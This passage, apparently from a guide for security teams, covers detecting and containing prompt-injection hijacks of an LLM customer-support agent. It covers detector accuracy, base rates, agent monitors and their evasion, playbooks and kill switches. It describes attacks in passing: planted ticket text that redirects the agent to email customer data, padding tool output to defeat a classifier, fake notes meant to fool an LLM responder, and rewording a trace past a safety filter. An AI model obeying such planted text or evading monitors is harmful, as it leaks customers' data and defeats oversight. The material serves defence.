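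Session 7c1e, the 10:42 hijacking, would pass all of these checks because the agent read one ticket, looked up one order and sent one email. Baselines are good at catching bulk theft, endless loops and the first use of a tool, but not an agent that does its usual amount of work for an attacker.

Attackers can also control some of the quantities that detectors measure. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each attacked trace, and the recall of one classifier that relied partly on the length of tool results fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They did not test whether the longer text would still have hijacked the agent.

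### How to read an AUROC

Most studies of detectors that learn from examples report an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at each alert threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen good one.

Suppose two hijacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.6, and three ordinary ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a hijacked session with an ordinary one. The hijacked session scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

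If each ordinary session appeared 1,000 times, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but an analyst working down the list would have to read 1,000 harmless sessions between the first hijacking and the second.

### Classifiers trained on traces

To train a classifier, the SOC collects traces that people have labelled harmless or hijacked and turns each one into a list of numbers. The classifier learns which numbers go with which label, then scores new traces. The SOC sets the score threshold using the training data and measures the classifier's performance on traces not used for training.

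*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares two ways of turning tool calls into numbers. The metadata version uses the tool's name, the length of its response and a short code computed from its arguments. The content version turns the arguments and the response into sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

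| Dataset | Harmless sessions | Attacked sessions | Tools | How Zavrak divided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | 605 | 3,797 | 34 | By task |
| ATBench | 502 | 497 | 2,084 | At random within each label |
| Combined | 1,939 | 4,294 | 2,118 | At random within each label |

The combined set contains the sessions from the other two and another 832 harmless ones. In each case, 70% of the data went to training, 10% to deciding when to stop training and 20% to the final test. RAS-Eval was divided by task, so no task in its test data had appeared in its training data.

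When Zavrak divided RAS-Eval by task, metadata alone gave an AUROC of 0.640, while content features gave between 0.891 and 0.917, depending on the type of neural network. When the same data was divided at random, the metadata score rose by 25.8 points to 0.898, and the same network's content score rose from 0.891 to 0.992. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can score well by recognising tasks from its training data. The shop's test scores could be inflated in a similar way if an attacker had sent the same planted text 30 times and copies landed in both the training and test data.

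XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, did best on RAS-Eval, with an AUROC of 0.975. It caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. On ATBench, where sessions are shorter and attacks subtler, no classifier had an AUROC above 0.784. Recall was also poor for attacks that changed only a tool's input. One of the neural networks caught 36.8% of the 57 such attacks in its test. The 10:42 email is arguably this kind of attack, since it differs from an ordinary reply mainly in its recipient.

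RAS-Eval may make the content classifiers look better than they are, because all the attacks ran on a single model while the harmless sessions came from eight. A classifier could partly be recognising how that model writes. Zavrak acknowledges this but could not rule it out with the available data. The performance gap between metadata and content classifiers is still large enough to matter for logging. If the shop deletes session text after 30 days, a content classifier has to run before then.

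A classifier can also identify the step where a session went wrong, which would save an analyst from reading all 20 events. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to do this, using 90% of 63,484 traces for training and the rest for testing. Half of the traces contained an error that the team had inserted. The errors were wrong reasoning, faulty tool calls, pointless detours and continuing with a task that was finished or impossible. General-purpose models struggled to find them without such training. However, none of the errors was an attack, and errors produced by a set procedure may be easier to learn than those that agents make on their own.

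Results on naturally occurring failures are less encouraging. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored detectors on 660 recorded runs from tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The detectors had the finished trace of each run, and their AUROCs for telling failed runs from successful ones ranged from 0.490 to 0.665. The promise of compensation is this kind of failure, and a detector that relies on the structure of a trace would probably miss it.

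### A language model that reads the trace

A language model can classify an agent's actions by their meaning, without labelled examples from the deployer. For each action, a program prompts the model with the user's request and the agent's actions up to and including that one. The model outputs yes or no for whether the action serves a goal the user didn't set, along with a reason. The program flags the session if any answer is yes.

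The prompt for AlignmentCheck, a monitor in Meta's LlamaFirewall software, includes each tool's name and arguments but leaves out the text that tools return. The monitor therefore never reads instructions planted in that text, which could mislead it as well as the agent, but it also can't see where a strange action came from. It depends on descriptive tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names, one version's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

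The question about the user's request doesn't suit the support agent, because in session 7c1e the user is the attacker and asked for the order details to be emailed to that address. The shop would do better to ask whether each action fits the purpose and permissions in the agent's inventory entry, and to tell the monitor whether the recipient's address belongs to the customer on the order. The shop must also choose whether to include the ticket. The monitor needs the ticket to identify which order the customer asked about, but including it exposes the monitor to any planted text.

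### The effect of rare hijackings

A detector's precision depends heavily on how many sessions are bad to begin with. Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* sessions, *bN* are hijacked and the detector flags *r* × *bN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless and it flags *f* × (1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels out:

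`precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)`

The support agent handles 10,000 sessions a day, one of which is hijacked. The table shows what a detector with 80% recall would produce. The last row uses a much higher base rate for comparison.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 10 | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% |
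| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 80 | 9.9 | 89% |

If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the alerts in the first row would take the SOC less than three hours a day, which seems reasonable for catching four hijackings in five. Those in the second row would take about 25 hours a day, full-time work for three analysts, and fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right. For half of all alerts to be right at this base rate and recall, the detector could flag at most one harmless session in 12,500.

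Few published tests are large enough to establish a rate that low. A detector that raised no false alarms in a vendor's test of 1,000 harmless sessions could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, or 30 false alerts a day at the shop. The shop can measure the rate better on its own traffic. Since almost all its sessions are harmless, the share that the detector flags is nearly the same as the false-positive rate. Recall is harder to measure, because the shop has to stage hijackings and count how many the detector catches.

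### Tests under more realistic conditions

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agent traces, including Zavrak's. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, six didn't test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one considered an attacker who adapts to the detector. They found the eleven through targeted searches, so they may have missed others.

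They then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift has 12,536 synthetic traces from five domains, including email and banking. From AgentDojo, the collection of recorded runs that Kekatos and colleagues used to test rules, they took 2,294 successful attacks and 392 harmless runs. They set the threshold of each trained classifier to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data and left it there. These are the results on AgentDrift, with precision calculated for an attack rate of 2%:

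| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural quantities | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 |
| The same, plus a count of each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Neural network reading the order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| AlignmentCheck prompt with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck prompt with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

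Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the detector in the second row raises about 12 false alerts for every true one, even at a hijacking rate of 2%, which is 200 times the rate in the shop's example. At the shop's rate of one hijacking in 10,000 sessions, the same detector would raise about 1,900 alerts a day, of which roughly one in 2,500 would be correct.

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. AgentDrift includes some designed to be hard to tell from attacks. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.117 with only ordinary harmless sessions and 0.039 with only hard ones. The shop has both kinds, since a customer who writes from a work address resembles an attacker more than most customers do.

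#### New tools

Agents acquire new tools, and suppliers rename old ones. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding a growing share of tool names during the test. When every name was known, the detectors that tracked individual tools did better than the one that used only the ten behavioural quantities. Once about half the calls involved unknown tools, the tool counts no longer helped, and when every name was hidden, they made detection worse. The neural network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false alarms rose from 4.5% to 73.7% of harmless sessions. The purely behavioural detector's AUROC stayed at 0.830.

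This happened because the network never learned to handle its placeholder for unknown tools, since every tool in its training data was known. Replacing one tool name in five with the placeholder during training kept false alarms between 5.3% and 7.0%, however many names the team hid, without reducing accuracy on known tools.

The support agent has only three tools, so a software update that renames two of them would make most of its calls unfamiliar to the detector. The SOC could receive thousands of alerts about an agent that was working normally. The shop should rerun its tests before any such update reaches the detector.

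#### New data

The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.520. The same kinds of detector reached between 0.741 and 0.996 when they trained on part of AgentDojo, so the benchmark can be learned.

Part of the explanation is that the best detectors had learned patterns left by the way the researchers made the data. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the successful attacks the team took from AgentDojo and in none of the harmless runs. A detector that learns those phrases gets an almost perfect score there but is useless against an attacker who writes something else. Zhao and colleagues found a similar shortcut in one source of their own data on agents with too many permissions. The permission a task needed always came first in the list, so a rule that used only each entry's position found all 510 unnecessary permissions without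 a mistake.

AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have helped. The Llama version flagged 90.0% of successful attacks and 17.3% of harmless runs, for a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. The Claude version flagged 88.3% of successful attacks and 3.8% of harmless runs, for a precision of 0.320, although there were so few harmless runs that the true precision could plausibly be from 0.203 to 0.591. Even 3.8% would mean 380 false alerts a day at the shop, and the same version flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions on AgentDrift.

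These results favour a language model over a classifier trained on someone else's data, but they don't support using either with its default settings. The study covers one pair of benchmarks, and all its detectors scored sessions after they had finished, which is too late to stop the first email.

#### Seven recommendations

Abbasi and colleagues address their recommendations to researchers, but a deployer can put most of them to a vendor as questions:

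1. Report precision at a fixed threshold for stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, next to the AUROC. Add a summary of precision across all thresholds, adjusted to the same rates.
2. Describe the harmless sessions behind each precision figure, and give false-positive rates for each kind of harmless session and recall for each kind of attack.
3. State what share of the tool calls in the test involved tools from the training data, and include a test with many new tools.
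4. Set thresholds without looking at the test data, and train the detector to cope with unknown tools.
5. Include a simple text classifier for comparison, to reveal whether wording alone gives the attacks away. Vary anything an attacker could control, such as the length of a tool's result.
6. When a detector fails on a new benchmark, check whether it could have learned that benchmark at all, and explain how the test counts attacks that didn't succeed.
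7. Test ready-made monitors in the same way, with the decision rule they come with.

A team that watches its own agents should check the threshold on local traffic before trusting the alerts. Moving the threshold can bring the number of alerts back to what the team can handle, but it doesn't improve the ranking. After this adjustment in one trial with unfamiliar tools, the neural network caught between 12% and 27% of attacks at a 2% attack rate.

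### Reducing the number of alerts

Raising an alert only when two signals flag the same session can reduce false alerts. Suppose a baseline and a classifier each catch 80% of hijackings and flag 1% of harmless sessions. If their mistakes were independent, requiring both would reduce false alerts from 100 a day to about one, but recall would fall to 64%. In practice their mistakes overlap. For example, both flag a customer who returns nine old orders at once. The SOC gains most from combining signals based on different evidence, such as the volume of queries and the ownership of an address.

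Another approach is to rank sessions and read the top ten each day. This keeps the workload constant, and the SOC can move a session up the list if the agent sent data outside the shop. But on a day with 30 hijackings, at least 20 would go unread. Grouping sessions by sender or similar wording helps, because 30 tickets with the same planted text then become one case.

The SOC can also use a test that needs little compute to choose which sessions a more compute-intensive model reads, though the model can't catch hijackings that the test discards. Suppose the test passes on 95% of hijackings and 5% of harmless sessions, or about 500 harmless sessions a day. If the model then flags 85% of the hijackings and 2% of the harmless sessions it receives, analysts get 10 false alerts and 0.8 true ones a day, the same as in the first row of the base-rate table. But the test selects harmless sessions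 that look suspicious, so they will probably be harder than average to classify. If the model flags 10% of them, the false alerts rise to 50 a day.

### The cost of auditing selected actions

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, evaluated a system of this kind that checks each action before the agent takes it, so the system can block the action. Rules first check the action and the steps before it. Some rules look for a single event, and others look for sequences, as SIEM rules do. If a rule matches, a language model reads the recent trace and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the session after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones.

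The team didn't write the final rules by hand. They started with one rule that selected every action able to change something or send information out. A second language model then studied the system's mistakes and proposed new rules and new instructions for the auditor. The team accepted a proposal only if it raised this score:

`J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × (C / C₀)`

TPR is the recall, FPR is the false-positive rate, and C/C₀ is the cost in tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) relative to the starting version. The result was tested on 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks. Of these, 81 were unsafe, some because of a malicious request and others because the agent was careless.

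| System | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Starting rule chooses | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules choose | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Tuning used 69% fewer tokens than auditing everything and halved the false alarms, but it missed more unsafe runs, including ten that the full audit caught. In five of those ten, the rules did not flag the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks that the benchmark had recorded only by element number, so no rule could have identified what the agent clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor reviewed the decisive action but rated it as less serious than it was.

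If the shop's sessions resembled these runs, auditing every action would use 478 million tokens a day, or $956 at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens. The tuned system would use 146 million, or $292. The saving could be larger, because more than half of the test runs were unsafe and harmless sessions should match fewer rules. In two simulated multi-agent systems, the tuned approach flagged all 20 attack runs and none of the 20 harmless ones, and used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than a full audit.

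The false alarms would be a bigger problem than the bill. A rate of 5.9% means about 590 a day at the shop, and the rate was 24.2% on a separate set of validation runs. The rate is high partly because the scoring formula gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false alarms. At the shop, an extra point of recall would catch one more hijacking every 100 days, while an extra point of false alarms would add 100 alerts every day. Deployers who tune a system this way should give false alarms far more weight.

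Some of the detections were also accidental. The auditor's provider has safety filters that refused to process some traces, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alert. Of the tuned system's 59 correct detections, 14 came only from refusals. Without them, recall would have been at least 55.6%. In one case the filter blocked a trace because the task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and removing that word let the trace through. Treating a refusal as an alert is sensible, but the SOC should count refusals separately, because a provider can change its filters at any time.

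Costs are much higher when traces are long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000. Although this was a single investigation rather than daily monitoring, it shows why a deployer of long-running agents can't simply have a model read everything.

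### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors the agents it uses internally, with four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model while it runs. The second is a model that reviews activity, the third is an agent that investigates, and the fourth is a further automated investigation. The system is meant to let people step in before an incident grows.

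The shop could build something similar from baselines, a model-based monitor and its own analysts, but probably without the probes, because a company that rents a model through an online service normally can't access the model's internal activations. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. A much smaller deployer can test its detector by replaying old incidents whenever the detector changes.

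*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several new vulnerabilities found during three weeks of testing. The tests covered the system as it stood on 21 July and excluded changes OpenAI was already making. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists monitoring during training and internal deployment among the company's main ways of learning how its models behave, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

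The shop can check that its own detector scores every session by comparing daily totals, as it does for emails. The number of sessions scored should match the number in the log.

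## Writing and automating response playbooks

At 10:43 the SIEM raises an alert on session 7c1e, and someone has to decide what to do with the support agent. Without a plan, the analyst on duty may spend the first ten minutes finding out who is allowed to switch the agent off and who will answer the tickets. A playbook records those decisions beforehand, when nobody is under pressure.

### The parts of a playbook

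A playbook needs a trigger, which is the alert or report that starts it, severity criteria clear enough that two analysts would rate the same facts alike, and a statement of who has the authority to take each step. The containment steps come next, along with the evidence to copy before anyone destroys it and a list of people to notify. The last part is an exit condition, a test for whether containment is complete. Without one, temporary restrictions tend to stay in place for months, or someone lifts them early because the ticket queue is long.

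The Coalition for Secure AI lists slightly different parts for a playbook: incident type, detection, triage and severity, containment, eradication and recovery, and communication. Its framework covers authority separately, in a sample table of duties. When a model has to be taken offline, the incident commander is accountable, an engineer does the work, the legal team advises, and the communications team is informed. The shop should add a deputy for each role and a time limit for responding, because the table doesn't cover what happens when the commander is unavailable.

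The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, suggests judging severity by asking whether sensitive data left the organisation, whether the assistant changed any records or permissions, and whether the system is down or running up costs. Responders should also ask whether the incident is still going on and whether the agent has broad permissions. They can answer the question about broad permissions in seconds if the agent's inventory entry is up to date.

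### The CACAO format

CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is an open format for playbooks that people, software or both can carry out. The current specification, OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, dates from November 2023. Each playbook is a JSON file with six parts: metadata, the workflow, definitions of agents and targets, extensions, markings that limit who may share the file, and digital signatures.

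The word "agent" has a different meaning in CACAO playbooks. According to COSSAS, which publishes the playbook software SOARCA, a CACAO agent is whatever executes a command, and a target is whatever the command acts on. An analyst or a SOAR server could be the agent, and the shop's support agent would be a target.

The workflow consists of steps. Besides a start and an end, there are steps that run commands, run another playbook, run several steps in parallel, or choose and repeat steps according to a condition. This simplified step holds a suspicious session:

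```
"action--hold-session": {
  "type": "action",
  "owner": "identity--soc-lead",
  "commands": [ { "type": "http-api",
                  "command": "/v1/hold?session=7c1e" } ],
  "agent": "http-api--soar-server",
  "targets": [ "http-api--agent-host" ],
  "timeout": 30000,
  "on_success": "action--copy-evidence",
  "on_failure": "action--phone-analyst"
}
```

The timeout is in milliseconds. If the host doesn't confirm the hold within 30 seconds, the SOAR moves to the failure step, which could be a manual command for the analyst to apply the hold. The timeout and the failure step are optional in CACAO, but the shop should always fill them in, because a containment step that fails silently leaves the agent running while everyone believes it has stopped.

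The metadata includes a severity score for the problem that the playbook deals with and an impact score for the disruption that running the playbook might cause. OASIS gives a purely investigative playbook as an example of an impact of 1 out of 100. A SOC could let its SOAR start low-impact playbooks unattended and require a person for the rest. The signatures also matter because anyone who can edit a playbook that stops agents can use it to stop them.

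### The Coalition for Secure AI's prompt-injection playbook

The coalition's incident response framework includes six sample playbooks. The one for prompt injection starts with a "prompt sanitizer", which scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack wording. If it finds any, the workflow branches according to where the text came from:

- For user input, it suspends the session and asks a person to review the history of prompts.
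- For retrieved text, it re-scores, filters or removes the document.
- For the agent's configuration, it takes the agent offline and starts a security review.

All three branches then send the SOC an alert with the trace and record the incident.

Separating the branches makes sense, because a poisoned configuration affects every session and a poisoned ticket may affect only one. But the branch for retrieved text never stops the agent. In session 7c1e the customer wrote the ticket and the agent fetched it with a tool, so a programmer could reasonably label it as user input or as retrieved text. The session would be suspended under the first label, but under the second the ticket would get a stricter check while the agent went on to send the email.

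None of the branches includes a check of what the agent has already done, a step to revoke credentials or an exit condition. They also have no step for copying evidence before containment, although the Coalition for Secure AI recommends this elsewhere in the same framework.

The sample also doesn't follow the CACAO schema. It uses a step type called "decision", which CACAO doesn't have, and links steps with "next_step" instead of "on_completion". Its action steps have no commands and name no CACAO agent to run them, though both are mandatory. Software that enforces the schema would reject the file. The coalition called the playbooks "immediately usable" when it announced the framework (CoSAI, 2025), but OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before another organisation can run them. The shop can use the sample as a checklist, but someone will have to write the commands.

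### Containment from mild to drastic

Responders to an agent incident have options besides leaving the agent running or shutting it down. Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, reports an interview with Bhakti Pitre of ServiceNow, which sells software for managing agents. Pitre would pause and investigate, rather than shut down, an agent that has stopped producing results. But Pitre would "pull the plug" on an agent authorized to give 10% discounts if it started giving 100% discounts after a prompt injection.

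The steps below run roughly from least to most disruptive. Each leaves something running.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval | Chosen calls, until a person agrees | All other calls, and any harmful call that a tired approver accepts |
| Make tools read-only | Emails, refunds and changes to records | Access to customer data, and leaks through read requests |
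| Pause memory writes | New planted notes | Notes already in memory, and the current session |
| End the session | This run of the agent | Other sessions, valid tokens, and tasks already passed to other agents |
| Revoke credentials | New logins, and calls to services that check for revocation | The program itself, services that don't check, and any keys the shop forgot |
| Isolate the host | All traffic to and from that machine | Copies on other machines, and stolen tokens in use elsewhere |
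| Stop all agents of that type | Every known copy | Unregistered copies, and other agents that read the same poisoned text |

Read-only access can still leak data. A tool that fetches web pages is read-only, but planted instructions can make the agent request a page on the attacker's server with a customer's details in the address, which the server will log. For the support agent, which has no web tool, read-only means it can draft replies but staff have to send them.

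Responders don't have to follow the table's rows in order. Pausing memory writes causes little disruption and keeps a planted note from reaching later sessions, so responders should do it first whenever they suspect a hijacking. If someone is using the agent's token from an unknown machine, ending the session won't stop them, so the team should go straight to revoking the token.

The right response also depends on the cause of the incident. For tool abuse, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends disabling the tools or making them read-only, requiring approval for high-impact actions, and replacing the tokens the agent's connections use. For a compromised plugin, it recommends disabling the plugin immediately and changing every key the plugin could have reached. Limiting the agent to read-only access would not have stopped the Postmark server, which held its own credential.

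Ending a session immediately can destroy evidence that the host hadn't yet written to disk, but copying it first gives the agent more time to act. If the copy takes two minutes, an agent that makes a call every three seconds could make 40 more calls. A hold avoids both problems because the host keeps the session in its current state and refuses its outgoing calls while the SOAR platform makes the copy.

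### Why a disabled agent may keep working

A "deactivate" button often acts on only one row of that table. Okta, which sells login and identity services, describes its kill switch for AI agents as a manual action in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens. Its existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them, although an Okta product page advertises deactivation as "an instant kill switch".

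How long the gap lasts depends on the tokens. According to Okta's *What is the lifetime of the JWT tokens*, access tokens from the company's built-in authorization server last 60 minutes, and customers can't change that. For an agent that makes a call every three seconds, the worst case is

`60 minutes × 60 seconds / 3 seconds per call = 1,200 calls`

after someone has disabled it. If the administrator acts at a random point in the token's life, the average is 600. A server that issued five-minute tokens would reduce the worst case to 100.

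Explicitly revoking a token may not end access immediately either. A service can check a token locally, by verifying its signature and expiry time, or ask the authorization server whether the token is still valid. In *Inactive token still works*, a thread on Okta's developer forum, a customer revoked a token and found that it still worked. The answer was that a local check can't detect revocation, so the service keeps accepting the token until it expires. Local checks are popular because they save a network call on every request. The shop therefore has to find out how its mail service, ticket system and order database each check tokens, and record this in the playbook.

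Okta's *using the logout endpoint and revoking user tokens* explains that logging out clears the session's cookies but does not revoke tokens already issued. Okta also offers a broader control called Universal Logout, but the table in *Universal Logout revocations* has no mark for custom authorization servers, so responders shouldn't count on it to revoke tokens those servers issued.

Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts Okta's own notes, lists a faster control called "Runtime Kill Switch" that reached Okta's preview environment on 2 December 2026. When an administrator deactivates an agent linked to Okta's Agent Gateway, the gateway stops accepting its requests, usually within seconds, even if its token is still valid. The 1,200-call calculation still applies to agents that reach services without going through the gateway. Okta also logs each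 request the gateway denies for this reason, so a responder can search for these events to confirm that the block works and see whether the agent is still trying.

Okta says that suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger its kill switch automatically, so a person has to activate it. It advises customers who need a quick response to set up SIEM alerts and keep a manual runbook.

### A playbook for the support agent

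The following playbook is for a suspected hijack of the support agent. It starts when version 3 of the shop's rule raises an alert or when a customer or staff member makes a report. The rule fires when the agent has read an order and then writes to an address the order's owner hasn't confirmed.

Severity has three levels. At level 1, no data has left the shop's systems. At level 2, one customer's details have leaked, and no other session shows the same pattern. Level 3 covers everything worse: several customers are affected, the attack continues in new sessions, or someone has used the agent's credentials from an unknown machine.

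| Minute | Step | Owner | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hold the session's outgoing calls and pause its memory writes | SOC lead | Automatic |
| 0 | Copy the trace, ticket, memory and a list of valid tokens' identifiers to the case file | SOC lead | Automatic |
| 1 | Find other sessions with the same sender, recipient or wording, and hold those still open | SOC lead | Automatic |
| 5 | Compare the recipient with the order and read the ticket | Analyst on call | Human |
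| 10 | If it is a false alarm, release the sessions and close the case. If not, end them, declare an incident and set its level | Analyst on call | Human |
| 12 | Require approval for every email to an unconfirmed address, in all sessions | Analyst on call | Human decision, automatic action |
| 15 | At level 3, revoke the agent's credentials and try an old token on each service | Engineer on call | Human |
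| 20 | At level 3, decide whether to stop the agent and bring in staff to answer tickets | Duarte or deputy | Human |
| 30 | At levels 2 and 3, give the privacy officer a list of the customers affected | Analyst on call | Human |
| 60 | Check the exit conditions | SOC lead | Human |

The SOC lead is responsible for fixing the automatic steps when they fail. The analyst may end sessions and require approvals without asking anyone. Only Duarte, as head of customer service, or the deputy may stop the whole agent, but if neither answers within ten minutes, the SOC lead may do it. The governance committee grants these powers in advance.

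The step at minute 12 covers only emails to unconfirmed addresses, which are a small share of the total, so it doesn't require the 56 hours of daily approvals that ruled out checking every session. If an old token still works at minute 15, the service is checking tokens locally, and the engineer has to block the agent at the gateway or isolate its host.

Under EU data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The analyst should therefore record the minute a suspected breach is confirmed. Nobody should reply to the sender of the ticket until the team has agreed what to say, since an attacker could learn from a reply which attempt worked.

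Containment ends when no session with the same wording or recipient is open, an hour has passed without a related alert, the case file is complete and a named person has taken over the investigation. If the engineer revoked credentials, every service must also refuse the old tokens. The approval rule stays in place until investigators have found the cause.

### When to automate a step

Automating a step saves time on true alerts and causes needless disruption on false ones. Suppose there are *n* false alerts for each true one, a wrongful action costs *C*, and acting automatically prevents harm worth *H* per true alert. Automation pays when

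`H > n × C`

The better of the shop's two example detectors raised 10 false alerts and 0.8 true ones a day. That is 12.5 false alerts for each true one, largely because hijackings are rare. If the automatic step suspends the whole agent for the 15 minutes an analyst takes to check an alert, about 100 tickets wait. If each delay costs $2, a wrongful suspension costs $200. Suspending the agent is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than 12.5 × $200, or $2,500, of harm per true alert.

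Holding one session delays one ticket:

| Automatic step | Cost of each false alert | Threshold at 12.5 false alerts per true one | Threshold at 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent | $200 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Hold one session | $2 | $25 | $250 |

Even with the worse detector, at 125 false alerts for each true one, the hold needs to prevent only $250 of harm to be worthwhile. It protects less than suspending the agent, because the attacker may have other sessions open. If the hold prevents 80% of the harm that a suspension would, suspension is better only when the harm at stake exceeds $12,375 per true alert.

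*H* includes only the harm between the automatic action and the moment an analyst would have acted anyway. That may be five minutes' worth with an analyst at the desk, but it could be several hours' worth at three in the morning with nobody on duty, so the same step can be worth automating at night and not during the day. A hold also does little harm only if somebody is there to release it, and the shop could lose a customer if the hold stays in place until morning.

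The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises choosing reversible containment and stopping the ongoing harm first. This advice supports automating the hold, the memory pause and the evidence copy, as the playbook does. Deleting a planted note from memory or closing a customer's account is harder to undo, and doing it a few minutes sooner helps little.

### How automation goes wrong

The calculation assumes that false alerts are independent, but they often have a common cause. If renamed tools set off many alerts at once, a SOAR that holds every flagged session will shut down customer service even though there is no attack. To limit the disruption, the shop could let the SOAR hold at most 20 sessions an hour, well above the normal 11 alerts a day, and have it phone the SOC lead when it reaches that limit.

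An attacker who learns of the limit could send 20 decoy tickets before the real one, so the SOAR shouldn't stop responding when it reaches the limit. It can apply the rule from minute 12 and hold every email to an unconfirmed address for approval, which protects customers while most tickets still get an answer.

Attackers may also want the outage itself. If three alerts in an hour automatically stopped the agent, anyone with an email account could shut down the shop's support desk the week before Christmas by sending three suspicious tickets. Alerts that outsiders can trigger should never stop the whole agent without a person's approval.

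Using a language model to choose the response creates a newer risk, because the alerts and log excerpts it reads contain text the attacker wrote. The ticket in 7c1e could include a fake SOC note stating that the alert is a drill and the session is safe to release. Or the text could lead the model to block the courier's servers. The responder has more authority than the support agent, so hijacking it would do more damage.

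### Limiting a model to a fixed list of actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, October 2026) tested one way to reduce that risk, using a responder in which the model never writes a command. The model reads an incident and picks from six actions: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the central server supplies. Apart from choosing the action, the model provides only its argument, such as the address to block.

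The server checks that the action is on the list and that the argument has the right form, inserts the argument into a prepared command, and scans the result for forbidden programs and characters. Small programs on each machine then run the command. The server also limits the number of actions per cycle, waits before repeating an action on the same target, and records the model's reasons. An attacker who fools the model can still influence its choice of action and target, but can't make it write a destructive command.

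The team ran three simulated attacks against a live system:

| Attack | Alerts | Actions the model proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 address blocks | Right action, right target |
| Remote control of a server | 14 | 1 process to kill | Right action, wrong target |
| Use of a stolen account | 14 | 4 address blocks | Wrong action: the account stayed active |

In the first attack, the model also chose correctly for an alert that contained planted instructions. In the second, it took the target from the wrong field, and the form check would have rejected it. The system was in manual-approval mode and carried out none of the 41 actions, so the test shows more about what the model proposes than about how well the safeguards stop a live command.

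In the third attack, the checks accepted the block because blocking an address is on the list and the address had a valid form, but the intruder could have logged in again from another address. The checks would also accept a block on the courier's address, so a deployer who uses this approach should add a list of systems that the responder may never touch.

Koutidis and colleagues also put a filter in front of the model, using a standard set of safety checks with little adjustment. They tested it on 200 hostile texts disguised as log entries and 1,000 ordinary log lines. The unprotected model recognised 25.0% of the hostile texts and the filtered one 94.5%, with one false alarm. But most of the hostile texts came from public collections of requests for harmful content. The filter may be worse at catching instructions to release a session or block a supplier, which look quite different.

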